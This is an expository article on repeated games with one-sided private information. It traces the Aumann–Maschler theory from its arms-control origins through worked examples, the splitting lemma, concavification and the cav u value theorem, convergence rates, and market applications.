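# Repeated Games with Private Information: Signalling, Learning and the Aumann–Maschler Results

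## The model and the basic dilemma

A repeated game with incomplete information is a mathematical model in which players go through the same interaction, the *stage game*, round after round. What each player gains in a round depends on everyone's actions and on a fixed fact, the *state*, which at least one player does not know. Renault's 2018 encyclopedia survey, *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, gives three examples: firms that compete for years without learning each other's production costs, traders who bargain over an asset whose final worth only some of them can judge, and a conflict in which one side can understand the other's internal messages. A player who knows the state would like to act on that knowledge, but the other players see those actions and can use them to make inferences about the state.

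Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, built the theory of this situation in the 1960s.

### Origins in the Geneva talks

In the early 1960s Oskar Morgenstern and Harold Kuhn founded Mathematica, a consulting firm in Princeton. From 1964 the firm worked for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which conducted the Geneva disarmament talks with the Soviet Union. Neither side knew how many weapons the other had, and, as Aumann points out in the *Foreword* (2015) to Mertens, Sorin and Zamir's *Repeated Games*, the number each side kept mattered, not the number it destroyed. Mathematica assembled a team of theorists that included John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. Aumann and Maschler, later joined by Richard Stearns, studied whether one side could infer the size of the other's arsenal from its tactics in earlier rounds of talks. Aumann told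 Hart (2006), in *An interview with Robert Aumann*, that American proposals might also change what the Russians believed about American weapons, and so what they did in later rounds.

Two bodies of theory were available. The first covered repeated games without private information, and its main result is the *folk theorem*. A *strategy* is a complete rule for how to act after any history of play, and an *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) gives the theorem for players who repeat a game forever and care about their average payoff. An average payoff for each player is possible in equilibrium exactly when some mixture of the stage game's outcomes produces these averages and no player gets less than the level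 to which the others could force that player down. In the Academy's prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 each and two who defect get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. If the game is played once, both players defect. If it is repeated forever, there is an equilibrium for every mixture that gives each player at least 1. Both players can even cooperate in every round, because anyone who defects gains 1 once and then faces defection forever. Players who discount the future can also cooperate if they are patient enough. With a *discount factor* δ, the weight of the next round relative to this one, defecting yields a discounted average of 3 − 2δ per round, which is no better than the 2 from cooperating once δ reaches 1/2. The theorem does not determine which of the many equilibrium outcomes will occur. Aumann named it in the 1970s, choosing "folk" because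 nobody could say who had found it first.

The other body of theory, on games with incomplete information, was new. If player 1 does not know player 2's payoffs, player 1's choice depends on a guess about them, on a guess about player 2's guess about player 1's payoffs, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this regress by imagining a lottery before play starts. The lottery assigns each player a *type*, which covers everything private about that player, such as payoffs, resources and beliefs about the others. Everyone knows the odds of the lottery, but each player sees only his or her own type. For example, two firms unsure of each other's costs are treated as firms picked at random from populations whose mix of costs is common knowledge. The players are then uncertain only about the result of a hidden draw,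 which game theorists already knew how to handle. This approach assumes that all the players' beliefs fit one common set of odds. Harsanyi calls such beliefs consistent and treats games without them separately.

Aumann, Maschler and Stearns combined repeated games with private information in reports to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968. The first dealt with gradual disarmament, an unusually difficult problem because neither side knew what a given agreement would be worth to itself. For years hardly anyone could get hold of the reports. Sorin writes in a review of *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* that he first came across them in 1978 as cryptic report numbers in someone else's bibliography, and got copies only because a colleague had them. Aumann and Maschler, with Stearns, published five of the papers in that book in 1995. Almost a third of it is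 new commentary on what others had done with the ideas in the meantime.

### The standard model

Aumann and Maschler's model, now standard, starts with a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. When both players know the game, repeating it adds nothing, because each can play the best one-round strategy every time and they have no common interest to protect with threats. Private information, however, makes the repeated game interesting.

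1. A lottery draws a state *k* from a finite list. Both players know the odds, which form the *prior* p.
2. Player 1, the *informed player*, learns the state. Player 2, the *uninformed player*, does not.
3. Each state has its own table of payoffs, all of the same size. In every round player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column at the same moment, and player 2 owes player 1 the entry of the table for the true state.
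4. Both see which row and column came up. Nobody announces the payment. The next round begins with the same state.

A strategy for player 2 gives the probability of choosing each column after every possible sequence of past rows and columns. Player 1's strategy does the same for rows, but may also depend on the state. Because only player 1 knows the state, the state is also player 1's type in Harsanyi's sense.

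The assumption that player 2 does not observe the payments is realistic in some applications, as with an asset whose worth becomes known only at the end. As Renault notes, it also involves no loss of generality. In the wider class of models, each player receives a signal after every round, and a modeller who wants the players to see their payoffs can include them in the signal. That class also allows any number of players, each with partial knowledge of the state. If the players' actions can change the state, the model becomes a *stochastic game*, which has its own theory.

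### Adding up the rounds

The solution of a repeated game depends on how the players combine the payments from each round. If the number of rounds T is known, the natural measure is the average of the T payments. If the game has no fixed end, a player may instead weight the payments by the discount factor δ, so that payments g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on are worth (1 − δ)(g₁ + δg₂ + δ²g₃ + …). Either way, the zero-sum game has a *value*, which is the average payoff that player 1 can guarantee and that player 2 can prevent player 1 from exceeding.

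Under both measures, the best strategy may depend on T or δ, which the players may not know. The uniform criterion removes that dependence. Player 1 can guarantee an amount w if, for every ε > 0, there is one strategy that earns at least w − ε on average in every game longer than some fixed length, whatever player 2 does. Likewise, player 2 can guarantee w if, for every ε > 0, one strategy keeps player 1's average to at most w + ε in all such games, whatever player 1 does. If both can guarantee the same w, it is the *uniform value*.

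The uniform value is the strongest of the three notions. Whenever it exists, the T-round values approach it as T grows and the discounted values approach it as δ approaches 1. The converse fails, as shown by an example by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir that Renault reports. Each player has private information, and the T-round values converge. Yet in the uniform sense, player 1 can guarantee at most −1/4, while player 2 cannot hold player 1 below 0.

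Aumann and Maschler had practical reasons for studying long games, which Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) summarize in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*. The players may not know when the game will end, or may know but find it too cumbersome to plan around. In either case, a strategy that does nearly as well as possible in every long game is a usable rule of thumb. Such a strategy also protects against errors about patience, since discount rates are hard to pin down and a firm or a government consists of people who discount differently. In *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, Neyman (2026) proves that a two-player zero-sum stochastic game with a uniform value has near-optimal strategies that shift only slightly when the players' time preferences shift slightly, and extends the analysis to other games played in stages.

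The infinite game need not have a value, though, even with only one informed player. Castellon Koltun and colleagues construct a game whose payoff depends only on the players' long-run behavior, yet the most player 1 can guarantee is less than the lowest payoff to which player 2 can limit player 1.

### Two small games

There are two states, a and b, each with probability 1/2. Renault's survey contains two 2×2 games, both from Aumann and Maschler's examples, in which the same knowledge has very different effects. The entries are payoffs to player 1.

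In what one might call the safe-row game, player 1 can only lose:

| | State a, Left | State a, Right | State b, Left | State b, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 should play Top in every round in state a and Bottom in every round in state b. This earns 0 per round, the most the table allows. Player 2 learns the state after one round but cannot use this to hurt player 1, because the row player 1 has chosen pays 0 in both columns. If player 1 ignored the information, the relevant table would be the average of the two, with −1/2 at Top-Left and Bottom-Right. The best player 1 could then do is toss a coin between the rows, losing 1/4 per round on average.

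The corner game pays 1 in a single corner, and the state determines which:

| | State a, Left | State a, Right | State b, Left | State b, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose player 1 again makes full use of the information, playing Top in state a and Bottom in state b. In the first round player 2 does not know the state, and player 1's expected payoff is 1/2 whichever column player 2 picks. But player 2 can infer the state from player 1's move, and then plays Right in state a, where it gives player 1 nothing in either row, and Left in state b. Player 1 therefore earns 0 from the second round on, and the average payoff over T rounds is 1/(2T).

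Suppose player 1 ignores the information and tosses a fair coin to choose between Top and Bottom every round. The average table has 1/2 at Top-Left and Bottom-Right and 0 elsewhere, so player 1 earns 1/4 per round on average against either column. Player 2 learns nothing about which table is being played, however long the game lasts.

If player 1 knows when the game will end, a mixture of the two plans does better than either in any game of two rounds or more. Player 1 tosses the coin until the last round and uses the information only then, when player 2 has no later round in which to exploit what it reveals. This earns an average of 1/4 + 1/(4T) per round.

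| Rounds | Full use from the start | Never use | Use in the last round only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.275 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.2525 |

The gain from knowing the end date shrinks as the game gets longer, and a player who does not know the date cannot get it. Impatience has a similar effect to a short game. Under discounting, full use of the information is worth (1 − δ)/2, so it beats the coin only if δ is below 1/2, meaning that player 1 values the next stage's payoff less than half as much as the current one's.

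Full use of the information hurts player 1 only because player 2 learns from it. Against an opponent who tossed a coin between the columns in every round and ignored player 1's moves, full use would earn 1/2 per round. If player 2 saw the payments, player 1 could not hide the state even by ignoring it. Player 2 could toss a coin between Left and Right, and whichever row player 1 chose, the pair would land on Top-Left or Bottom-Right half the time. The payment there is 1 in one state and 0 in the other, so player 2 would know the state after two rounds on average and could then hold player 1's long-run earnings to 0, whatever strategy player 1 used.

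When Hart asked for the big insight of the work, Aumann said that "in the long run, you cannot use information without revealing it." This hardly matters in the safe-row game, but it is decisive in the corner game. By Aumann and Maschler's general theorem on the value of such games, the long-run value of the corner game is 1/4, exactly what player 1 gets by ignoring the information. The result is not obvious, because player 1 can reveal part of the information rather than all or none of it. Player 1 could play Top 60 per cent of the time in state a and 40 per cent in state b. That earns 0.30 in the opening round instead of 0.25, and player 2 learns rather little from a single Top or Bottom. After a hundred rounds, however, player 2 could infer the state almost for certain from the count of Tops.

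## How actions change beliefs

Suppose player 1 plays the compromise strategy in the corner game, choosing Top 60 per cent of the time in state a and 40 per cent of the time in state b. Player 2 initially assigns probability 1/2 to each state. The probability that the state is a and player 1 plays Top is 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the probability that the state is b and player 1 plays Top is 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.2. The total probability of Top is therefore 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so after seeing Top, player 2 should assign probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 to state a. After seeing Bottom, player 2 should assign probability 0.4 to state a.

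This is Bayes' rule. Write p(k) for the prior probability of state k and x(i|k) for the probability that player 1 picks action i in state k. The overall probability of action i is x̄(i), the sum over all states of p(k)x(i|k). The posterior after action i is then

p(k|i) = p(k) x(i|k) / x̄(i).

This posterior becomes the prior for the next round. Each Top multiplies the odds of a against b by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each Bottom divides them by 1.5, so one Top and one Bottom cancel out. If the state is a, a hundred rounds typically produce about 60 Tops and 40 Bottoms, which leaves odds of 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,300 to 1, in favour of a.

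Player 2's moves reveal nothing about the state, because player 2 chooses columns without knowing it. A given column is therefore equally likely in every state and cancels out of the formula. As Castellon Koltun and colleagues note, this means the posterior after any history does not depend on player 2's strategy. The columns matter only if player 1 reacts to them, for example by playing Top more often after Left.

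### Beliefs as a martingale

In the example, Top and Bottom are equally likely and lead to posteriors of 0.6 and 0.4, whose average is the prior of 0.5. In general, the average of the possible posteriors, each weighted by its probability, equals the prior. The posterior p(k|i) times x̄(i), the probability of reaching it, is p(k)x(i|k). Summing this over all actions i gives p(k), because player 1's action probabilities in state k sum to one.

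The same holds in every later round. After one Top the belief is 0.6, so the next move is Top with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Top would raise the belief to about 0.69, and Bottom, with probability 0.48, would return it to 0.5, so the expected belief is still 0.6. A process whose expected value tomorrow equals its value today is called a *martingale*. Beliefs are martingales because if player 2 expected the next move to raise the probability of state a, they would have reason to raise it now.

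The expectation here is player 2's. When the state is a, player 1 knows this and expects the first round to move player 2's belief in a from 0.5 to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. In state b, player 1 expects it to fall to 0.48. So player 2's belief moves towards the truth on average, but player 2 cannot predict in which direction. Averaged over both states, player 1 cannot push beliefs one way, because if Top makes state a look more likely, Bottom must make it look less likely.

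### The splitting lemma

Within that constraint, player 1 can do anything. This is Aumann and Maschler's *splitting lemma*:

Suppose the prior p is a weighted average of beliefs p₁, …, pₙ, with positive weights λ₁, …, λₙ that add up to one. Then player 1 can choose among n messages, with probabilities that depend on the state, so that message s has overall probability λₛ and moves player 2's belief to pₛ.

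The proof consists of writing down the odds. In state k, let player 1 send message s with probability

x(s|k) = λₛ pₛ(k) / p(k).

For each state k with p(k) > 0, the probabilities x(s|k) = λₛpₛ(k)/p(k) add up to one, because the sum of λₛpₛ(k) over the messages is p(k) by assumption. The overall probability of message s is the sum of p(k)x(s|k) = λₛpₛ(k) over the states, which is λₛ because pₛ is a probability distribution. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of state k after message s is λₛpₛ(k)/λₛ = pₛ(k). If a state has prior probability zero, every pₛ also gives it probability zero, and player 1's message probabilities in that state do not matter.

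Tomala (2021), in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*, explains why this works. The joint probability of message s and state k is λₛpₛ(k). Drawing the message first and then a state conditional on it gives the same joint probabilities as drawing the state first and then a message conditional on it. Player 1 draws the message after the state, but player 2, who sees only the message, reasons as if the message had been drawn first.

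Suppose the prior probability of state a is 1/2, and player 1 wants player 2 to end up either certain of state a or assigning it probability 1/3. These two beliefs must occur with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, since 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. By the formula, player 1 sends the first message half the time in state a and never in state b. The larger move, to certainty, is less common than the smaller move in the other direction.

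Player 1 can use the choice of row as a message. Even with only two rows, player 1 can produce three or more posteriors by sending a longer message over several rounds, which barely affect the average payoff in a long game. Full disclosure is the split that moves every belief to 0 or 1, and ignoring the information is the split that leaves the belief unchanged. *Markov games with frequent actions and incomplete information* (2013) states the lemma in terms of how far an informed player can "manipulate" the other's belief by a public announcement.

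### A game that rewards partial disclosure

Player 1 should use the information freely in the safe-row game, but in the corner game should ignore it in the long run. In a third example from Renault's survey, player 1 should do something in between. The two states are again equally likely, player 2 now has three columns, and the entries are payoffs to player 1.

| | a, Left | a, Middle | a, Right | b, Left | b, Middle | b, Right |
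|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If player 1 reveals the state, player 2 plays Middle in state a and Left in state b, and player 1 earns 0. If player 1 ignores the state, both rows give average payoffs of 2, 2 and 0 against Left, Middle and Right, so player 2 plays Right and player 1 again earns 0.

Now let player 1 split the belief of 1/2 into 3/4 and 1/4, with equal weights. By the formula in the lemma, player 1 should choose Top with probability (1/2 × 3/4)/(1/2) = 3/4 in state a and with probability 1/4 in state b. Player 1 draws once, before the first round, and then plays the chosen row for good. Player 2's belief in state a moves to 3/4 on seeing Top or 1/4 on seeing Bottom, and stays there, since later rounds only repeat the same row. The expected payoffs per round are then:

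| Row that player 1 has chosen | Belief in state a | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3/4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom | 1/4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Whatever player 2 does, player 1 earns at least 1 per round on average, which is the most player 1 can guarantee in the long run. Right was a safe column at a belief of 1/2 because its payoffs of 2 and −2 cancelled. They no longer cancel after Top, because state a, where Top against Right pays player 1 2, is now three times as likely as state b. Middle pays player 1 nothing in state a but 4 in state b, which still has probability 1/4.

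The guarantee is an average over the states and the draw. One time in four, the draw gives player 1 the row that points to the wrong state. In state a, for example, player 1 may have to play Bottom and lose 2 in every round that player 2 plays Right. Without these draws, the row would reveal the state and player 1's guarantee would return to 0.

### Using information moves beliefs

The later proofs need a measure of how much player 1 uses the information in a round. In state k, player 1 picks action i with probability x(i|k). Player 2, who does not know the state, expects action i with probability x̄(i). The natural measure is the sum of |x(i|k) − x̄(i)| over the actions, averaged over the states with weights p(k). It is zero if player 1 ignores the state.

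Measure the movement of beliefs in the same way, by adding up |p(k|i) − p(k)| over the states and averaging over the actions with weights x̄(i). The two quantities are equal. Bayes' rule gives x̄(i)p(k|i) = p(k)x(i|k), and therefore

x̄(i) |p(k|i) − p(k)| = p(k) |x(i|k) − x̄(i)|.

Summing the left side over states and actions gives the expected movement of beliefs, and summing the right side gives the information used. In the corner game, the 60/40 plan uses 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 in the first round, and it moves the probabilities of states a and b by 0.1 each, which also totals 0.2. The lottery in the three-column game uses 0.5, and full disclosure uses 1.

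This limits how much player 1 can gain by using the information. Playing the average odds x̄ in every state instead would change the round's expected payoff by at most M times the information used, where M is the largest absolute payoff in the tables. Player 1's gain from the information in that round is therefore at most M times the expected movement of player 2's belief. The 60/40 plan gains 0.05 in its first round, well below its limit of 0.2.

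### Why total learning is limited

Player 1 cannot keep moving player 2's beliefs by large amounts, because player 2's initial uncertainty is limited. Take a single state with prior probability p, and let pₜ be the probability player 2 assigns to it after t rounds.

1. The square of one round's change is (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)² = pₜ₊₁² − 2pₜ₊₁pₜ + pₜ². Since pₜ₊₁ equals pₜ on average, the expected value of this is the expected value of pₜ₊₁² minus that of pₜ².
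2. Add this up over T rounds. Everything cancels except the last term and the first, so the expected total of the squared changes is the expected value of p_T² minus p².
3. A probability is never larger than 1, so p_T² is at most p_T, and p_T is p on average. The total is therefore at most p − p² = p(1 − p), however long the game lasts.
4. An average of sizes never exceeds the square root of the average of their squares. The expected size of the change per round is thus at most √(p(1 − p)/T).

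Summing over the states shows that, over T rounds, the average movement of beliefs per round is at most the sum of √(p(k)(1 − p(k))) over all states k, divided by √T. With two equally likely states, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so the average movement per round is at most 0.1 over 100 rounds and 0.01 over 10,000.

The quantity p(1 − p) measures the uncertainty in a belief p, and is largest at 1/2 and zero at certainty. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that the expected sum of squared changes in a belief equals the expected fall in p(1 − p). In their example, someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the probability that both will be heads. The belief starts at 1/4, where p(1 − p) is 3/16, and ends at 0 or 1, where it is zero, so the expected fall is 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the belief goes to 1/2 and then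 to 0 or 1, and the squared changes add up to 5/16. If it is tails, the belief drops to 0 and stays there, for a total of 1/16. Each case has probability 1/2, so the average is 3/16.

The budget applies only to someone who updates correctly. Augenblick and Rabin tested the equality on more than three thousand forecasters, who gave running probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their beliefs moved 20 per cent more than their growing certainty justified.

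The 60/40 plan shows how the budget runs out. Player 1 behaves the same way in every round, yet the information used falls from 0.2 when player 2's belief is 1/2 to 0.072 when it is 0.9. Once player 2 is nearly sure of state a, player 2 already expects Top about 60 per cent of the time, so player 1's behaviour is no longer unexpected.

The cap applies to the squares of the movements, so their total size can still grow with the length of the game. Player 1 could move the belief up or down by about 1/(2√T) in each of T rounds, for a total of order √T. Neyman (2012), in *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games*, reports the exact limit for two states, which Mertens and Zamir found in 1977. The largest possible total is about √(2/π), or 0.80, times √T, which is fairly close to the simple bound of √T.

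The older bound on how much beliefs can change, which uses the sum of √(p(1 − p)) over the states' prior probabilities p, is much looser when there are many states. With d equally likely states, the sum is √(d − 1), or about 32 for 1,024 states. Neyman replaces it with √(2 ln d), about 3.7 in the same case, by limiting the change in beliefs using entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For two or three states, the older bound is still better.

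Player 2's belief is a martingale between 0 and 1, so it eventually settles down. The belief moves only as much as player 1 uses the information, so once it stops moving, player 1 is no longer using the information. Castellon Koltun and colleagues prove a version of this for the whole remaining game. Once the belief is very likely to stay close to its current value forever, each possible course of future play has almost the same probability in every state that player 2 still considers plausible. Player 1 therefore plays almost as if they did not know the state.

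### What player 2 must know

Player 2 must know player 1's strategy, meaning the probability of each row in each state, to compute a posterior from the rows she sees. If player 1 swapped the probabilities in the corner game and played Top 40 per cent of the time in state a and 60 per cent in state b, Top should lower the belief in a to 0.4. A player 2 who still assumed the original probabilities would raise it to 0.6 and, after a hundred rounds, would probably be almost certain of the wrong state.

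In a game with a fixed number of rounds, the value can be calculated as if player 2 knew player 1's strategy. Sorin explains that, by the minmax theorem, the most player 1 can guarantee is the same whether or not player 2 learns that strategy in advance, as long as player 2 does not learn the state. If the game has no fixed end, player 2 needs one strategy that works against everything player 1 might do. A plan based on posteriors does not, because it responds to one particular strategy of player 1. Aumann and Maschler solved this by having player 2 keep track of payoffs instead of beliefs.

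## What private information is worth

Since player 2's beliefs eventually settle, player 1 plays most of a long game almost as if the state were unknown. The information's value depends on how well player 1 does when playing this way and on which beliefs player 1 can first lead player 2 to hold.

### Playing without the information

Call a strategy *non-revealing* if its rows do not depend on the state, so that player 2's belief never moves. When player 1 plays this way, only the average table matters. Each of its entries is the average of the corresponding entries in the state tables, weighted by the probabilities in p. Write u(p) for the value of this average game:

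u(p) = max over x, min over y, of the sum over states k of p(k)Gᵏ(x, y).

Here x is a mix of rows, y is a mix of columns, and Gᵏ(x, y) is the expected payoff in state k. Player 1 can secure u(p) per round by always using the best x.

With two states, let p be the probability of state a. In the corner game, the average table has p at Top-Left, 1 − p at Bottom-Right and 0 elsewhere. If player 1 plays Top with probability x, their expected payoff is xp against Left and (1 − x)(1 − p) against Right. These are equal at x = 1 − p, so u(p) = p(1 − p), which is 1/4 at p = 1/2. The safe-row game's average table is the same with p and 1 − p swapped and the signs reversed, so its u(p) is −p(1 − p).

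In the three-column game, if p is at least 1/2, Top gives Player 1 at least as much as Bottom in every column. Its payoff is 4p against Left, 4 − 4p against Middle and 4p − 2 against Right. Player 2 never plays Left, because Right always gives Player 1 less. Player 2's best column is Right until p reaches 3/4 and Middle after that, so u(p) is the smaller of 4p − 2 and 4 − 4p. By symmetry, u(p) is the smaller of 4p and 2 − 4p when p is below 1/2. The graph is shaped like an M, with zeros at p = 0, 1/2 and 1 and peaks of 1 at p = 1/4 and 3/4.

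### Concavification

A function is concave if no straight line between two points of its graph rises above the graph. The *concavification* of u, written cav u, is the smallest concave function that lies on or above u. With two states, the graph of cav u looks like a string stretched tight over the graph of u from one end to the other.

Equivalently, cav u(p) is the largest value of λ₁u(p₁) + … + λₙu(pₙ) over all ways of writing p as a weighted average λ₁p₁ + … + λₙpₙ of beliefs. For any such average, the splitting lemma shows that player 1 can induce the beliefs p₁, …, pₙ with probabilities λ₁, …, λₙ. So cav u(p) is the most player 1 can earn by disclosing information once and ignoring the state afterwards.

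In the corner game u is already concave, so cav u = u and player 1 should disclose nothing. In the safe-row game u sags below its end points, which are both 0, so cav u is 0 at every belief and full disclosure achieves it. In the three-column game the string runs up to the first peak of the M, straight across to the second and down again:

cav u(p) = min(4p, 1, 4 − 4p).

At p = 1/2, player 1 splits the belief equally between 1/4 and 3/4 and earns 1. At p = 0.4, player 1 uses the same two beliefs with weights 0.7 and 0.3 and still earns 1, compared with 0.4 from ignoring the state. At p = 0.1, the concave envelope touches the graph of the non-revealing value, so player 1 should disclose nothing, play Bottom forever and earn 0.4.

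| Long-run payoff at p = 1/2 | Ignore the state | Reveal the state | Best possible, cav u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-row game | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Corner game | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Three-column game | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If neither player knew the state, player 1 would earn u(p). The information is therefore worth cav u(p) − u(p) per round in the long run, which is 1/4 in the safe-row game, 0 in the corner game and 1 in the three-column game.

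### The theorem and its proof

Aumann and Maschler proved that for every prior p the repeated game has a uniform value, equal to cav u(p). Renault gives the full proof, which has three parts.

Player 1 can guarantee cav u(p) in a game of any length. Let pₛ and λₛ be the beliefs and weights that produce cav u(p). After learning the state k, player 1 privately draws a label s with the probabilities given by the splitting lemma, and in every round plays the row mix that is optimal in the average game at pₛ. Given the label s, the states have probabilities pₛ, and the rows carry no further information about the state. Player 1 therefore expects at least u(pₛ) in every round, whatever player 2 does. The average of u(pₛ) over the labels is cav u(p). Player 1 does not have to announce the label, but the guarantee holds even if player 2 works it out.

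Player 1 also cannot get much more than that. Suppose player 2 knows player 1's strategy, whatever it is, for a game of T rounds. This knowledge does not change the value when the length is fixed. After each round t, player 2 computes the posterior pₜ and plays the column mix that is best in the average game at pₜ.

1. If player 1 ignored the state in the following round and played the average odds, player 1 would earn at most u(pₜ).
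2. Using the information adds at most M times the expected movement of player 2's belief in that round, where M is the largest absolute payoff in the tables.
3. By definition u(pₜ) is at most cav u(pₜ). Because cav u is concave, its average over all the beliefs that player 2 might hold is at most its value at the average belief. The average belief is p, so player 1's expected payoff in the round is at most cav u(p) plus the gain from step 2.
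4. Over T rounds the average movement of beliefs is at most the sum of √(p(k)(1 − p(k))) over the states, divided by √T.

Writing v_T(p) for the value of the T-round game, the two parts together give

cav u(p) ≤ v_T(p) ≤ cav u(p) + (M/√T) × the sum over states of √(p(k)(1 − p(k))).

In the corner game at p = 1/2, M and the sum both equal 1, so the value of a 100-round game is at most 0.1 above 1/4, and the value of a 10,000-round game is at most 0.01 above it.

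Player 2 still needs one strategy that works in every long game against every strategy of player 1. Player 2 picks T large enough that v_T(p) is within ε of cav u(p), then plays an optimal T-round strategy and restarts it every T rounds, ignoring all earlier play. This works because an optimal T-round strategy bounds player 1's average payoff in each state separately, and these bounds average to v_T(p) under the prior. Nothing player 1 did in earlier blocks can raise them. An unfinished last block matters less as the game gets longer, so player 2 holds player 1 to about cav u(p). Both players can therefore guarantee cav u(p), up to ε, in all sufficiently long games, so cav u(p) is the uniform value.

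This strategy is cruder than tracking payoffs because it discards everything learned in each block and requires solving a T-round game.

### Games of known length

When player 1 knows how long the game will last, the information is usually worth somewhat more than cav u − u. The values of short games can be computed recursively. Over T + 1 rounds, player 1's total is the first-round payoff plus T times the expected value of v_T at the new belief. Player 1 chooses the first move to maximize this sum, and player 2 chooses it to minimize the sum.

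The corner game with two rounds illustrates the recursion. In a single round, player 1 uses the information fully and player 2 picks the column that gives a payoff in the less likely state, so v₁(p) is the smaller of p and 1 − p. With two rounds and a starting belief of 1/2, suppose player 1 first plays the row that fits the state with probability x, where x is at least 1/2. This earns x/2 against either column, but it also moves player 2's belief to x or 1 − x, so the last round is worth 1 − x. The total is 1 − x/2, which is largest at x = 1/2. Player 1 should wait until the last round to use the information, because using it earlier loses twice as much in the last round as it gains in the first.

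Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, carried this calculation up to five rounds. Waiting until the last round to use the information is exactly optimal in games of up to three rounds. In longer games, player 1 does slightly better by revealing a little information earlier. With four rounds the value is 0.321 per round, compared with 0.3125 from waiting, and with five it is 0.307, compared with 0.300. In the three-column game, the value is 2 for a single round and falls to its long-run level of 1 with two.

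In every game of this kind, the value per round never rises as the number of rounds grows, and it never drops below cav u. As a function of the prior, it is concave and piecewise linear. With discounting, the value can have a kink at every rational belief. Renault reports a 1967 result by Mayberry showing this for the corner game with very impatient players, whose discount factor lies between 0 and 1/3.

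### How fast the advantage fades

The error term in the theorem shrinks like 1/√T, and Shmuel Zamir proved in the early 1970s that this order is the best possible for these games in general. In the corner game, however, the excess over cav u after five rounds is 0.057, far below the 0.45 that the bound allows.

A game that Mertens and Zamir analysed in 1976 makes the reason visible. The entries are again payoffs to player 1.

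| | State a, Left | State a, Right | State b, Left | State b, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

In each state, Bottom's payoffs are the negatives of Top's. A player 1 who ignores the state can earn 0 by playing each row with probability 1/2, and cannot guarantee more at any belief. So u and cav u are 0 everywhere, and the information has no value in the long run.

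Suppose, however, that the two states are equally likely and the game lasts 100 rounds. In state a, player 1 picks at random one of the sequences of 100 rows that contain more Tops than Bottoms. In state b, player 1 picks one with more Bottoms than Tops. A tied sequence may go to either state. To player 2, who does not know the state, the rows look exactly like tosses of a fair coin. In 100 tosses, the surplus of one side over the other averages about 8. If player 2 always plays Left, player 1 gains 3 for each surplus Top in state a and loses 2 for each surplus Bottom in state b. The average over the two states is (24 − 16)/2 = 4, or 0.04 per round. If player 2 always plays Right, player 1 loses 8 in state a and gains 16 in state b, which again averages 4. Player 2 cannot gain by switching between columns in response to the rows either, because as long as Top and Bottom look equally likely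 in the next round, player 1's expected payoff in that round is the same against both columns. That payoff equals the expected size of the change in player 2's belief in state a.

The typical surplus in T tosses grows like √T, so the payoff per round falls like 1/√T. Mertens and Zamir found that, for every prior p, √T × v_T(p) approaches the height of the standard normal curve at the point with probability p to its left as T grows. This height is about 0.40 at p = 1/2 and about 0.18 at p = 0.1. The normal curve appears because, from player 2's point of view, player 1's plan consists of many small independent tosses, and the sum of such tosses is approximately normal.

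Convergence is slower if player 2 receives a signal after each round rather than observing the rows. Renault explains that the theorem still holds once u is redefined. Player 1 may now use any strategy, even one that depends on the state, provided that player 2's signals have the same distribution in every state whichever column player 2 plays. If no such strategy exists at a belief, u is set to minus infinity there. In the corner game, player 1 therefore earns nothing in the long run when player 2 also sees the payments, because only the two certain beliefs remain available for splitting and u is 0 at both.

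Zamir showed that the error can be of order 1/T^(1/3) instead of 1/√T when signals depend only on the actions. A rough calculation suggests where the cube root comes from. Suppose player 2 can learn about player 1's row only by playing a column that worsens player 2's own payoff, and plays it at random in a fraction η of the rounds. Player 2 then loses an amount of order η per round. This gives player 2 only ηT observations, so the cap on learning limits player 1's gain from the information to about 1/√(ηT) per round. Player 2 does best to balance this gain against the loss from observing, which makes η about 1/T^(1/3). After a million rounds, the error is of order 1/100, compared with 1/1,000 under full observation.

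### Markets and persuasion

The normal curve also appears in work on financial markets. In 2003 Bernard De Meyer and Moussa Saley modelled trading as a repeated game in which one side knows more than the other about an asset's value. Models of stock prices commonly assume that prices follow *Brownian motion*, the continuous path that results from adding up many tiny random steps. In this game, Brownian motion instead emerges from the players' strategies, because an informed trader who wants to profit over many rounds has to randomize to limit what the trades reveal. The result suggests that strategic trading could cause price fluctuations usually attributed to outside news, though it depends on a stylized, zero-sum market. De Meyer and Marino later extended the model to traders who each hold private information.

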